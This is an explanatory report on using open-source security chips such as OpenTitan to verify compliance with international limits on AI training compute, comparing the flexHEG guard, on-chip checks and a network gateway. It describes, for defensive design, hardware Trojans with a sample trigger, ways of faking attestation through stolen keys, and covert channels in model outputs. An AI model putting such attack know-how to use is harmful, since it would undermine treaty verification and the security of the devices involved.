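# Open-source secure hardware as a basis for AI verification chips

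## What a verification chip must prove to two rival states

A verification chip records how AI computers run and signs reports about them for someone who does not own those computers. Researchers have proposed such chips as a way for states to check each other's compliance with future limits on AI, such as a ceiling on the computing power used to train a single model. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised processors running for months, and an inspector can count processors but can hardly count data or algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms that check compliance. Verification chips would be one of these mechanisms, along with chip tracking, on-site inspection and export controls.

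Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, every agreement on nuclear weapons relied on what each side could find out without the other's help. That works poorly for computing. A satellite photograph shows roughly how big a data centre is, but not whether its machines are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions, so the state being checked has to cooperate. The party whose AI hardware is checked is usually called the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier, and under a reciprocal treaty each state is both.

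Any device that sits in the Prover's building and reports to the Verifier has to satisfy two governments, each with the skill to sabotage it. One candidate is hardware whose design anyone can read. OpenTitan and Caliptra are designs for the part of a chip that protects its secret keys and checks its software. Sanctum and Keystone isolate a region of a processor from other software, and CHERI limits which memory each piece of a program can access. Companies and universities built these designs for ordinary computer security, not for verifying treaties.

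### Two fears about one device

The Verifier fears that the Prover will fool the device. The Prover owns the building, the power supply and the server that holds the device, and has years to work on it. The Prover could extract the device's secret key and sign false reports on another machine. It could also feed the device innocuous data while the real work runs elsewhere, or open the casing, change a connection and close it again.

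The Prover, by contrast, fears having a rival's instrument beside its most valuable models. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that a designer could hide functions for espionage or sabotage in a monitoring device. Data collected for legitimate verification can also harm the Prover. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to object to any scheme that reveals where their chips are. They recall that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus to attack him.

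*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let an Executive Council disable chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance. A device that only reports is easier to accept, but reporting and control can be hard to separate. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose an auditable processor that guards each AI chip (the flexHEG design). They keep the circuit that destroys the device's secrets on tampering separate from that processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But the design also allows the processor to block the AI chip if the owner has not installed a firmware update within, say, three months, so whoever signs the updates could stop the chips by withholding them.

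A casing that nobody can open keeps the Prover from tampering, but it also keeps the Prover from finding out what is inside. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to address this conflict, though they admit these would be challenging. Both sides would agree on a single design, as simple as possible and open to inspection. The Prover would scan the devices, take a random sample apart and limit what each one can transmit, preferably keeping them all off the internet so that no one can send a command to thousands at once. The Verifier would rely on a supply chain it trusts and on tamper-evident casings, which show afterwards that someone has interfered. Inspectors would examine a random selection of these casings.

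### How a device signs for the code a server loaded

Any such device relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file that gives the same string, so the hash identifies a file without revealing it. With a digital signature, the owner signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

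Suppose a server in the Prover's data centre has a small security chip on its circuit board, and the Verifier wants a record of the software the server loaded this morning. The steps below adapt an example from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues' *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference architecture for such reports.

1. In the factory, the chip acquires a private key of its own, the device key. The manufacturer then uses the manufacturer's key to sign a certificate, which states that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of this model.
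2. When the power comes on, the chip runs a small program in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. The program checks the signature on the chip's main firmware against a public key stored beside it. The private half, the firmware key, belongs to whoever approves the firmware. If the signature is wrong, the chip stops. This is secure boot.
3. Before the server's processor starts, the chip reads the server's bootloader (the program that loads everything else) and stores its hash. The bootloader then hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel hashes the AI program. Each layer measures the next before the next one runs, and the chip keeps the results where later layers cannot change them. Nobody signs anything yet.
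4. The Verifier sends a random number. The chip joins it to the list of hashes and signs both with the device key. This is attestation. The random number shows that the record is fresh and not a copy of last week's.
5. The Verifier checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key and the record with the device's public key, then compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

The read-only program and the device key are the chip's root of trust. They check whatever runs after them, but nothing in the machine checks them. Birkholz and colleagues therefore include an outside party, the Endorser, who vouches for this first layer. In the example the Endorser is the manufacturer, so trusting any of the record requires trusting the manufacturer.

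Someone with the right key could cheat without breaking the cryptography. A holder of the manufacturer's key could certify a "chip" that exists only as software on a laptop. A holder of the firmware key could approve firmware that signs whatever its author likes, and anyone who extracts a device key could sign anything as that one machine. In commercial products, according to Baker and colleagues, the hardware vendor normally approves the code. They suggest that if the Verifier distrusts the vendor, it may be possible to revoke the vendor's keys and let the Verifier approve the code instead. This would reassure the Verifier but give the Prover more reason to worry.

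The chip can also put a valid signature on a false record, because it relies on data from other components. Birkholz and colleagues note that the Trusted Platform Module, a standard security chip, collects no measurements itself and signs values that other components supply. In the example, the chip reads the bootloader directly but gets the hash of the AI program from the kernel, so a compromised kernel can misreport it. The bottom layer has a similar weakness. Baker and colleagues note that malicious firmware that attests to itself might conceal that it is malicious, and that the Verifier may have to use a microscope to scan the memory that stores the firmware.

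*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines hardware attestation as signed evidence of a component's identity, configuration and operating state. The certificate covers the identity and the hashes cover the configuration, but the record describes the operating state only at start-up. To check the chip after that, Baker and colleagues suggest measures such as a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, or queries at random moments. Harack and colleagues describe queries every few seconds, but note that AI chips fail often enough that a missing answer is poor evidence of tampering.

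The Verifier can check the hashed records by demanding the underlying data for only a random sample of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the calculation for records of data-centre traffic. If the Prover has falsified a fraction *p* of its records and the Verifier demands the data behind *k* records chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 demands give a 96% chance, however many records there are. This holds only if the device computed the hashes correctly.

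An enclave is a region of a processor that protects a program from an untrustworthy kernel by isolating it from the operating system and other programs. In some designs, a small, highly privileged program called the security monitor creates the enclaves and keeps them isolated from each other. If the program that records the server's work runs in an enclave, the Prover's operating system can prevent it from starting but cannot read or alter it, and the hardware can attest to its code as it does to the bootloader's. Enclaves also protect the Prover. Both sides can approve a test program, then the Prover can supply a secret model in encrypted form and the Verifier can supply secret test questions. The program outputs only the agreed result.

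Commercial versions of this already exist, called confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The security record is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust products. Harack and colleagues observe that Nvidia did not intend the version in its Hopper AI chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks, which a state with its own data centre is best placed to mount.

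### From published code to a working chip

Everything above assumes that the finished chip matches what its designers intended. Their source code goes through several stages to become a chip, and different companies usually handle those stages.

Engineers first write the chip's logic as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuits do on each tick of the clock. Few teams write all of it, since suppliers sell ready-made blocks for common functions. A bought-in block can contain a hardware Trojan, a malicious change hidden in a chip's design or manufacture. *VeriChat* (2026), which presents an AI assistant for checking hardware, demonstrates this with an encryption block. When the bytes DE, AD and BE arrive in that order, the circuit begins to leak the secret key through the output for a status light. Random input produces a given three-byte sequence about once in 16.8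 million tries, so a fast test rig could find this trigger. Random testing would almost certainly miss a sixteen-byte trigger.

Synthesis software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The software's supplier, or an intruder on the computers that run it, could add gates that the RTL doesn't describe. The design company or a contractor then uses other software to arrange the gates into the layout, the geometric pattern for every layer of the chip. This step uses a library of standard cells, ready-made gate shapes that often come from the foundry (the factory that makes the chip). *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) studies how suitable such libraries are for inserting Trojans, and it cites an earlier demonstration in silicon of a Trojan added to a finished layout.

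A mask maker turns the layout into patterned plates and could alter a pattern. The foundry projects the patterns onto a silicon wafer. It could tamper with the chip without changing any pattern, because a dopant-level Trojan alters the impurity atoms that control how a transistor conducts but leaves the transistor's shape as drawn. An assembly company cuts the wafer into pieces called dies and mounts them in packages, and it could mount a different die.

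The last step is key loading, when an operator who writes the device key into each chip can keep a copy. Some chips generate the key internally, which prevents this, but someone still decides which public keys to certify.

"Open source" usually covers the RTL at the start of this path, often with firmware, documentation and tests. It seldom covers the layout, because foundries treat their cell libraries and process rules as confidential, and it cannot cover manufacturing or the private keys. A reader cannot always rebuild the missing stages from the RTL. Baker and colleagues note that the design tools may give a different result on each run, and that processing a modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

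Cankaya and colleagues take these obstacles as a reason to avoid the problem. They cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary who can plant malicious blocks, use dopant-level Trojans or swap dies. Their device is a network tap at the edge of the data centre. It uses passive optical splitters that let the Prover see every hash that leaves, so the two sides do not have to trust the same processor. This is a serious but incomplete alternative, because it still requires physical monitoring of the building and, later, a secure cluster that checks the Prover's data without showing it to the Verifier.

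### Six questions to put to any design

1. Is the whole design public, including firmware and layout? Public RTL lets both sides look for flaws in the logic and leaves them ignorant of anything that later stages added. Harack and colleagues favour open development because it draws in other states, companies and bounty hunters, whose combined testing even a great power would struggle to match. There is some anecdotal support: one expert told Baker and colleagues of a laboratory that does "90%" of its attack testing on open hardware, which is easier to study.

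2. Can anyone show that the manufactured chip matches the design? Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, although inspectors can examine older and simpler chips more reliably. A match may still mislead. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of a decoy, a genuine root of trust that sits on the chip and controls nothing.

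3. Who holds the keys and approves updates? Firmware has bugs, so somebody must be able to replace it, and the same power can install a backdoor. Petrie and colleagues would allow anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states to set the rules that the firmware enforces.

4. Does it withstand the party that owns the machine? The owner can measure side channels, the information that leaks through timing, power use or radiation, and can attempt fault injection, for example using a laser to make the chip compute wrongly. A tamper-responsive device reacts at once, typically by erasing its keys. Harack and colleagues consider protection of this kind very difficult against a state willing to spend time and money. Many of the academic and industry security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that these scenarios differ from the ones they normally defend against.

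5. Can it see the relevant data and keep up with it? Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a device on a single 100-gigabit link, a typical connection at the edge of a data centre, must process millions of packets a second. This question conflicts with the second, since the chips that inspectors can check most easily are likely to be slower.

6. Would both states accept it? *How to Catch a GPU* assesses technical feasibility and leaves sovereignty and commercial friction aside. There is a precedent for joint work, in that American and Soviet teams developed nuclear verification equipment together, and Harack and colleagues note that the effort behind the 1987 treaty's inspection technology began years before anyone signed. The position of the device matters as well as its origin. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra as recommended bases for a guard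 processor, and warns that a processor placed between an AI chip and the outside world creates a single point of failure. A state might welcome a chip that watches its data centre and still refuse one whose breakdown would halt it.

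## Proposed AI verification devices and what they need from a chip

How fast a verification chip must run and how much physical tampering it must withstand depend heavily on where it sits. Researchers have proposed devices that sit beside each AI accelerator (the specialised processor that does the training), inside the accelerator, or on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world.

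### A guard on the accelerator's data path

The flexHEG design places its guard, called the guarantee processor, beside the accelerator. In *Part II* of their three-part report on the design, Petrie and Aarne (2025) add a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering. The processor checks the work locally and signs a certificate that the work complied, so the model and its training data never leave the machine.

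An owner can feed false readings to a guarantee processor that only monitors the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an interlock, in which the enclosure forces all data entering or leaving the accelerator to pass through the guarantee processor. The processor also encrypts all outgoing data. When a group of accelerators starts a job together, each guarantee processor generates a session key, encrypts it with the public keys of the approved machines and sends it to them. Other machines cannot decrypt the data, so the guarantee processors can identify which accelerators are cooperating. The guarantee processor can treat the accelerator as a black box, which helps when neither state trusts the company that made it.

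Encrypting a chip's data traffic slows the chip down. An Nvidia H100 accelerator exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators over Nvidia's short-range NVLink connections, and 128 gigabytes a second with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the H100's computing power. Traffic with the wider network is the easiest to guard, and it passes through a network card. Current cards carry up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second and already contain encryption hardware. Operators can also swap them for another manufacturer's, as Amazon does in some of its servers, so Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for an outside team to build the guard.

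But a guard on the network card cannot monitor all the traffic between accelerators. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 Blackwell accelerators (the generation after the H100) exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card. The guard would instead have to read the accelerators' memory over the server's internal bus, and Petrie and Aarne concede that a sophisticated owner may be able to falsify those readings.

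A guard that sees all the data still has to establish what the accelerator did with it. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer declare each operation as it runs and that the guarantee processor recompute a random part of the results. Ideally it could re-check the work of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (blocks of parallel arithmetic units) on a Blackwell chip, which takes about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. If the owner falsifies the output of one multiprocessor on a thousand occasions, and the guarantee processor checks one multiprocessor at random each time, the chance that it misses every falsification is (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%.

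The older H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 simple (8-bit) operations a second. A 192nd of that is about ten trillion, which is still a lot for a security chip. Petrie and Aarne say that a slower processor might be enough.

A ceiling on the total computation behind a model is one of the more tractable rules, and they sketch how the guards could enforce it across a whole cluster:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on to clear its memory. Each guard starts a new session with its count at zero.
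2. The guard adds up the operations its own accelerator performs.
3. Whenever data leaves, the guard attaches its whole log, which lists every session that contributed to the data and the count for each.
4. The receiving guard adds any sessions missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

The log keeps a separate entry for each accelerator to prevent double counting. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and passes it back. A single running total would come to 5,000 instead of 3,000, because it would count the first accelerator's work twice. For a million accelerators, the log takes only about 30 megabytes.

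A developer could evade a per-run cap on operations by disguising the output of one training run as fresh data for the next. The guard could therefore hash all incoming data and require either an auditor's confirmation that the data is genuine or proof that the hash is several months old. With a cap of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations by chaining runs together.

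### Why both states might believe the guard

The first measure Petrie and Aarne suggest against hidden backdoors is publishing the design, so that inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. This is their only measure meant to show directly that a particular chip matches its design, and it depends entirely on the quality of the scans.

Another option is to run some or all of the checks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. A saboteur in the factory cannot know which part of an FPGA will later hold the secret key. The chip's repetitive structure should make irregularities easier to spot, and users can load any of several equivalent configurations, so a Trojan aimed at one spot will probably miss its target. Cankaya and colleagues, who also rely on FPGAs, note that some parts, such as the input and output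 connections, do have fixed positions. The configuration file and the software that produces it would need the same scrutiny as a published chip design.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from different manufacturers and running the same instructions on all of them. With three processors, the device can detect a disagreement and use the majority result. This protects the result but not secrets, since a processor can leak a key while still calculating correctly. Petrie and Aarne point out that extra processors also give a saboteur more ways to stop the accelerator. If two rival states each supply one of the three processors, the supplier of the third decides the outcome whenever the two states' processors disagree.

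In their threat analysis, Petrie and Aarne expect that a state subject to verification might help design the device and plant a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack. An open design gives the other side a chance to find such a flaw but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### How strong the casing has to be

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a device that only reports. An owner who has to open thousands of machines will leave traces on some of them, so inspectors do not need to stop every break-in. A device that enforces a rule has to react before the owner gets through the enclosure, because an owner who has openly abandoned the treaty will not care about leaving traces.

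Devices usually detect a break-in by continuously measuring the resistance or capacitance of a mesh of fine conductors embedded in the wall, with a battery in case someone cuts the power. Alternatively, the device can derive its secret key from the mesh's unique electrical properties (a physically unclonable function), so that drilling through the wall destroys the key. This needs no battery, but regenerating the key may take seconds, and the key still travels along wires that an attacker might probe. Once the device detects tampering, it can erase its keys. To disable the accelerator permanently, Petrie and Aarne suggest a surge of stored charge or a thin layer of nanothermite, which burns intensely.

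Commercial enclosures of this quality exist, though not for AI accelerators. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest level of FIPS 140, the American certification for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. For verification, the cost per device matters most, because an attack that takes a specialist laboratory a month per machine is impractical against a data centre with 100,000 machines.

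AI accelerators are also hard to seal. Each gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to cross the boundary. They also break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. If repairs require opening the enclosure, the owner can use them as an excuse to get inside. Designers could seal in spare accelerators, but this works better in racks where every accelerator connects through central switches than in Google's systems, where the accelerators form a grid and a failed one disrupts the routes around it.

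### Updates that several parties must sign

A phone accepts new firmware if it carries the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne replace this single signer with a list of *n* parties and accept an update once *k* of them have signed. The guarantee processor hashes the new firmware and skips any signature from a party that is not on the list. It also skips signatures from parties it has already counted, so that one party cannot supply all *k*. It checks the rest against the stored public keys and installs the firmware when the number of valid signatures reaches *k*.

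The protection then depends on the choice of *k* and *n*. Suppose the signers are two rival states and a neutral body, and any two signatures suffice. Neither state can install a backdoor alone, but a state that wins over the neutral body can impose an update on the other. Requiring all three signatures removes that danger but lets either state block the repair of a security flaw, including one it is exploiting. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, with a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range. Changes to the list of signers should probably have the strictest threshold, since Petrie and Aarne's scheme lets an update change who may approve the next one.

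Secret updates are harder to rule out. A signature proves that a party approved an update, but to prove that it did not secretly approve another, the party would need hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its private key.

Whether the owner must install updates depends on whether the device reports or enforces. If it only reports, owners can update when they like, because each signed report shows which version of the rules the device applied. A device that enforces new rules on a reluctant owner needs something like a licence that expires, where each new licence specifies the oldest firmware version allowed. Operators can bring licences in without an internet connection by using a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. To limit the power of whoever issues the licences, designers could build in a minimum set of rules that nobody can revoke, under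 which the accelerator keeps running at reduced speed. But then nobody could fix a flaw in that minimum set without the owner's cooperation.

### Inside the AI chip or beside it

Building the checks into the accelerator would give the clearest view of what it is doing. Baker and colleagues describe a design for this in a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed. Secure boot would force the AI chips and the processors that manage them to run approved system software. For each job, the Prover would declare whether it is training a model or using one, and which parts of memory hold the model and the data. The software would compare the declaration with what the chip does and sign a certificate. The chip would also track the number of certificates with a counter that can only go up, to stop the Prover from hiding a job by deleting its certificate.

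Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of the current and next generation of AI chips are up to this, and their evidence is the record of commercial products:

- In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, despite its high security certification.
- Researchers have found many vulnerabilities in SGX, the enclave technology that Intel introduced in 2015.
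- Apple, SpaceX, Nvidia and makers of Android devices have all shipped secure boot that somebody later got around.
- One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a chip or region of a chip dedicated to protecting keys) that they had got hold of.

The record has improved in places. Breaking secure boot on an iPhone was common in the early 2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have not been updated for years. Lists like this are also biased, because a flaw is listed only if someone looks for it and publishes. A chip with no known flaws may have had fewer people attacking it, which may well be true of AI chips. When Baker and colleagues checked, Nvidia had no programme for paying outsiders who report flaws, and academics told them that hardware companies rarely hire leading security laboratories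 to attack their products. Intel said its own staff found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024.

Their stronger argument is that the maker of an accelerator that also verifies itself earns money from its computing, not its verification, and security features can slow the chip or delay its release. Many of the experts they interviewed recommended a separate hardware security module, but Nvidia's chips rely on a processor with broader duties. Flaws in the circuits or the read-only firmware usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre accelerators in 2023. At $30,000 each, replacing that many would cost about $120 billion.

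A new design would also take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in guard would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after an accelerator maker starts work on the guard.

A separate device avoids much of this. Its makers can use a slow, simple design and a supply chain that the Verifier trusts, and its users can fit it to existing servers and replace it without replacing the accelerators. Baker and colleagues consider network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between machines, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use. They admit that dedicated security chips also have a poor record, and the Intel module that the graduate student broke was designed specifically for security. They therefore claim only that separate devices are easier to make secure, and cheaper to replace when they turn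 out to be insecure.

With external devices, the Verifier loses precision. A tap on a 100-gigabyte-a-second link would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it can keep only a sample. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the code its owner declared. Power readings are even less precise, because an AI chip may achieve anything from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the job. Baker and colleagues conclude that external devices suit agreements in which a small amount of hidden computing does little harm. That condition will get harder to meet, since developers need less and less computation to reach a given level of capability.

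Their research agenda therefore still includes the inside of the chip. They call for thoroughly checked public designs, devoted only to security, that would handle secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, and they want chip makers to adopt them. Petrie and Aarne want something similar, an open block of circuitry that would first go into a network card and could later move onto an accelerator board. They name OpenTitan as a possible starting point. With either design, the Verifier would still have to rule out a decoy.

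### A gateway without a shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues published the "Secure Gateway Device" in June 2026. It is a network tap at the edge of the data centre that hashes all the traffic that passes, because a state that secretly trains or uses a model generally has to get the results out of the building.

Hashes alone would not be enough, because a sender can hide messages in places that no later audit could check. The device therefore cleans outgoing traffic before it lets it go:

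1. A component called an active warden overwrites parts of each packet's header that the sender can choose freely, such as port numbers and starting sequence numbers. The new values must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections, but neither side can be allowed to choose them. So each side's own random number generator commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two. The result is random as long as one side is honest.
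2. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which wipes out most messages hidden in their timing.
3. A hash processor that the Verifier relies on hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, over a dedicated optical fibre.
4. The hashes pass through a second re-timing stage, under the Prover's control, so that the hash processor cannot signal to the Verifier by varying its timing.

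The passive optical splitters let the Prover recompute every hash and let the Verifier confirm that the Prover's re-timing stage has not altered the hashes. A splitter has no logic in which to hide a Trojan, so Cankaya and colleagues describe the design as relying on physics rather than on any single trusted device. When the Verifier later demands the data behind a sample of the hashes, a secure cluster re-runs the work to check whether it produces the same traffic.

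The Prover has to keep all that data. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators that generates 200 million tokens (word fragments) a second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this comes to about 40 gigabytes a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The researchers also found that if each hash covered a single token, the Verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and read the Prover's output by matching the hashes. Hashing at least ten tokens together makes this impractical.

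The trade-off is that the design does not monitor what happens inside the data centre, so it can hinder the removal of a secret workload's results by a state but cannot show that no such workload ran. It also does not restrict hidden messages coming in. Separate safeguards are needed to stop data leaving by radio, through the power lines or by any other route.

The largest leak is in the AI's own output. When a cluster re-runs a model on the same prompt, small rounding differences can change the result, so the check has to tolerate some variation. The Prover can hide about 0.1 bits per token within that tolerance. With 200,000 accelerators at full output, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues present this as a worst case, in which the Prover controls every response and uses the whole cluster to answer queries.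 By comparison, faked hardware failures would leak about a kilobit a day. Making the model's output exactly repeatable would fix the larger leak. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that reportedly does this with little loss of speed, though a treaty would need to require developers to make their outputs repeatable.

Without a shared processor, each side still has to trust processors of its own. The Verifier relies on its hash processor, which sits in the Prover's building, so it would want that device to have a key, a tamper-evident casing and attestation, much like a flexHEG guard. The Prover does not need to trust the hash processor, because it can check everything the device sends. Open hardware would help most in the secure cluster that handles the Prover's raw data, but the paper leaves that cluster to others.

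### How much of this exists

Governments drafting a treaty today would start with measures other than these devices. Of the eight proposed agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven include on-site inspectors. Only four include checks on the chip, and the same four include checks by external devices. According to the paper, a regime combining such checks with inspectors and cameras would probably work, partly because the inspecting body could cut the power to a monitored facility if other measures failed. The paper leaves open whether external devices can cover older chips that have no security features. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as closest to ready, and expect that a determined state could get around both on-chip and external devices until research makes substantial progress.

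Prototypes implement only parts of the designs. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of power use, so it tests the sensing but not the interlock. The software is somewhat more developed, and an open-source tool can sign a limited certificate of how a model was produced. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing signed training records when Petrie and Aarne wrote. All of these records are only as trustworthy as the commercial security hardware they rely on.

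The gateway was still a design in June 2026. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. They argue that the parts have been proven separately. Other researchers have cleaned packet headers at 100 gigabits a second on commercial switches, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA-based taps to time-stamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Nobody has yet tested the combined design by attacking it, and security designs tend to fail where their parts are combined.

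FlexHEG would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million, including 10 to 40 person-years for the guarantee processor's circuit design alone. Research grants for flexHEG totaled $4.1 million in 2024, according to Baker and colleagues.

### A specification

Together, the proposals imply two devices, one that only reports and a harder one that can also stop an accelerator. The figures below come from Petrie and Aarne and from Cankaya and colleagues.

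| | A device that reports | A device that can also block |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Secure boot that refuses older firmware; a private device key; attestation; hashing and signatures, ideally ones that resist quantum computers; random numbers; a reliable clock; storage for months of logs | The same, plus control of the only data route into the accelerator and of the keys that encrypt its traffic |
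| Data rate | 100 gigabits a second per link at the edge of the data centre, and about 320 for the whole traffic of a 100,000-accelerator cluster | 800 gigabits a second per network card, with a path to 1,600 |
| Computing power | Enough to hash the traffic, or a sample of it | Ideally 1/192 of the accelerator's, to re-check its results |
| Tamper protection | Tamper-evident casing that inspectors check at random; resistance to side channels and fault injection | Tamper-responsive casing with its own battery, which erases keys or disables the accelerator |
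| Updates | Approval by *k* of *n* parties; the owner installs them voluntarily, and every report states the version | The same, plus expiring licences and a minimum set of rules that nobody can revoke |

A small security chip could plausibly supply most of the functions in the left-hand column, but it will not encrypt 800 gigabits a second or recompute trillions of operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could read from a buffer on the data path and control a separate encryption engine, while other hardware moves the data. This keeps the part that both states must audit small. But the guarantee processor must be able to read everything that passes through the buffer, so the states would need to extend the audit at least to the buffer.

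## OpenTitan: an open-source security chip in commercial use

OpenTitan is a public design for a root of trust, and Petrie and Aarne name it as a possible starting point for the processor that guards an AI accelerator. It already provides much of what a reporting device would need. Because it has been made into a finished product, laboratories can test real chips as well as read the published code.

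### From black boxes to Chromebooks

Google began putting ready-made roots of trust into its devices in 2009. According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), the vendors gave it little or no access to the source code, so it could not fully understand how secure the products were. By 2014 it had concluded that it needed a design of its own. It started OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, which still runs the project. The other partners include ETH Zurich, the German security company G+D Mobile Security, the disk makers Seagate and Western Digital, and the Taiwanese chip makers Nuvoton and Winbond.

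OpenTitan's timeline shows that engineers froze the first chip's RTL in June 2023 and had validated samples in February 2024. Nuvoton began production a year later. Chromebooks with the chip were on sale by March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow?* named two Dell laptops as the first models.

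It is less clear whether the chip has reached Google's data centres. In March 2026 Google said that it was preparing the deployment and expected it later that year. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, an undated post by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute that tested the chip, also describes the deployment as coming in the near future. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* mentions "several Google products and services" without naming data centres. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on finding bugs in such chips, mentions only Chromebooks. Google does not appear to have announced that the deployment has taken place. As of January 2025, the root of trust in its data centres was Titan, an earlier chip of Google's own, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*. The confirmed commercial record is therefore a few months in laptops,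 which are attacked far more often by thieves and malware than by government laboratories.

### Earl Grey, Darjeeling and the parts inside

OpenTitan comes in several versions. Earl Grey, which Nuvoton makes, is a stand-alone chip. Darjeeling is a block of circuitry that designers build into a larger chip, and the chip company Rivos has announced that it uses Darjeeling in its server processors. Peppermint is a smaller block for wearables and similar devices.

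Inspectors could remove an Earl Grey chip from a circuit board and dissect it without touching the Prover's accelerators. A Darjeeling block would sit closer to the data, but it would be built into a large processor whose designer would control everything around it. The risk of a decoy is also greater with Darjeeling, because inspectors would have to trace the block's connections through someone else's chip.

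Earl Grey's datasheet, published by OpenTitan, describes these main parts:

- The Ibex core runs the chip's software. It is a 32-bit processor that uses RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement without a licence fee. A second copy of the core runs the same program in lockstep, so that a fault in one copy produces a mismatch.
- The cryptographic engines are separate circuits for encryption, for hashing and for the arithmetic on very large numbers that signatures require.
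- The random-number source starts from physical noise in an analog circuit. Digital circuits test the noise and turn it into random numbers for making keys.
- The key manager derives secret keys in hardware and keeps them out of reach of software.
- The life-cycle controller records whether the chip is in testing, development or production, or back with its maker for fault analysis. Engineers need deep access to a chip in testing, and a chip in production must refuse it.
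- The alert handler collects alarms from the other parts and triggers the chip's response.

Earl Grey has one megabyte of flash memory, 128 kilobytes of main working memory and 32 kilobytes of read-only memory (ROM), which is small by data-centre standards. A small chip is easier to audit but has little room for records. A megabyte holds 32,768 hashes of 32 bytes each, so a log with one hash a minute would fill it in about 23 days, even if the flash held no firmware. A device that keeps logs for months would have to store them on an ordinary disk. The chip could sign each entry together with a hash of the previous one, so that any later change or gap would be detectable.

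### From read-only memory to the Owner's code

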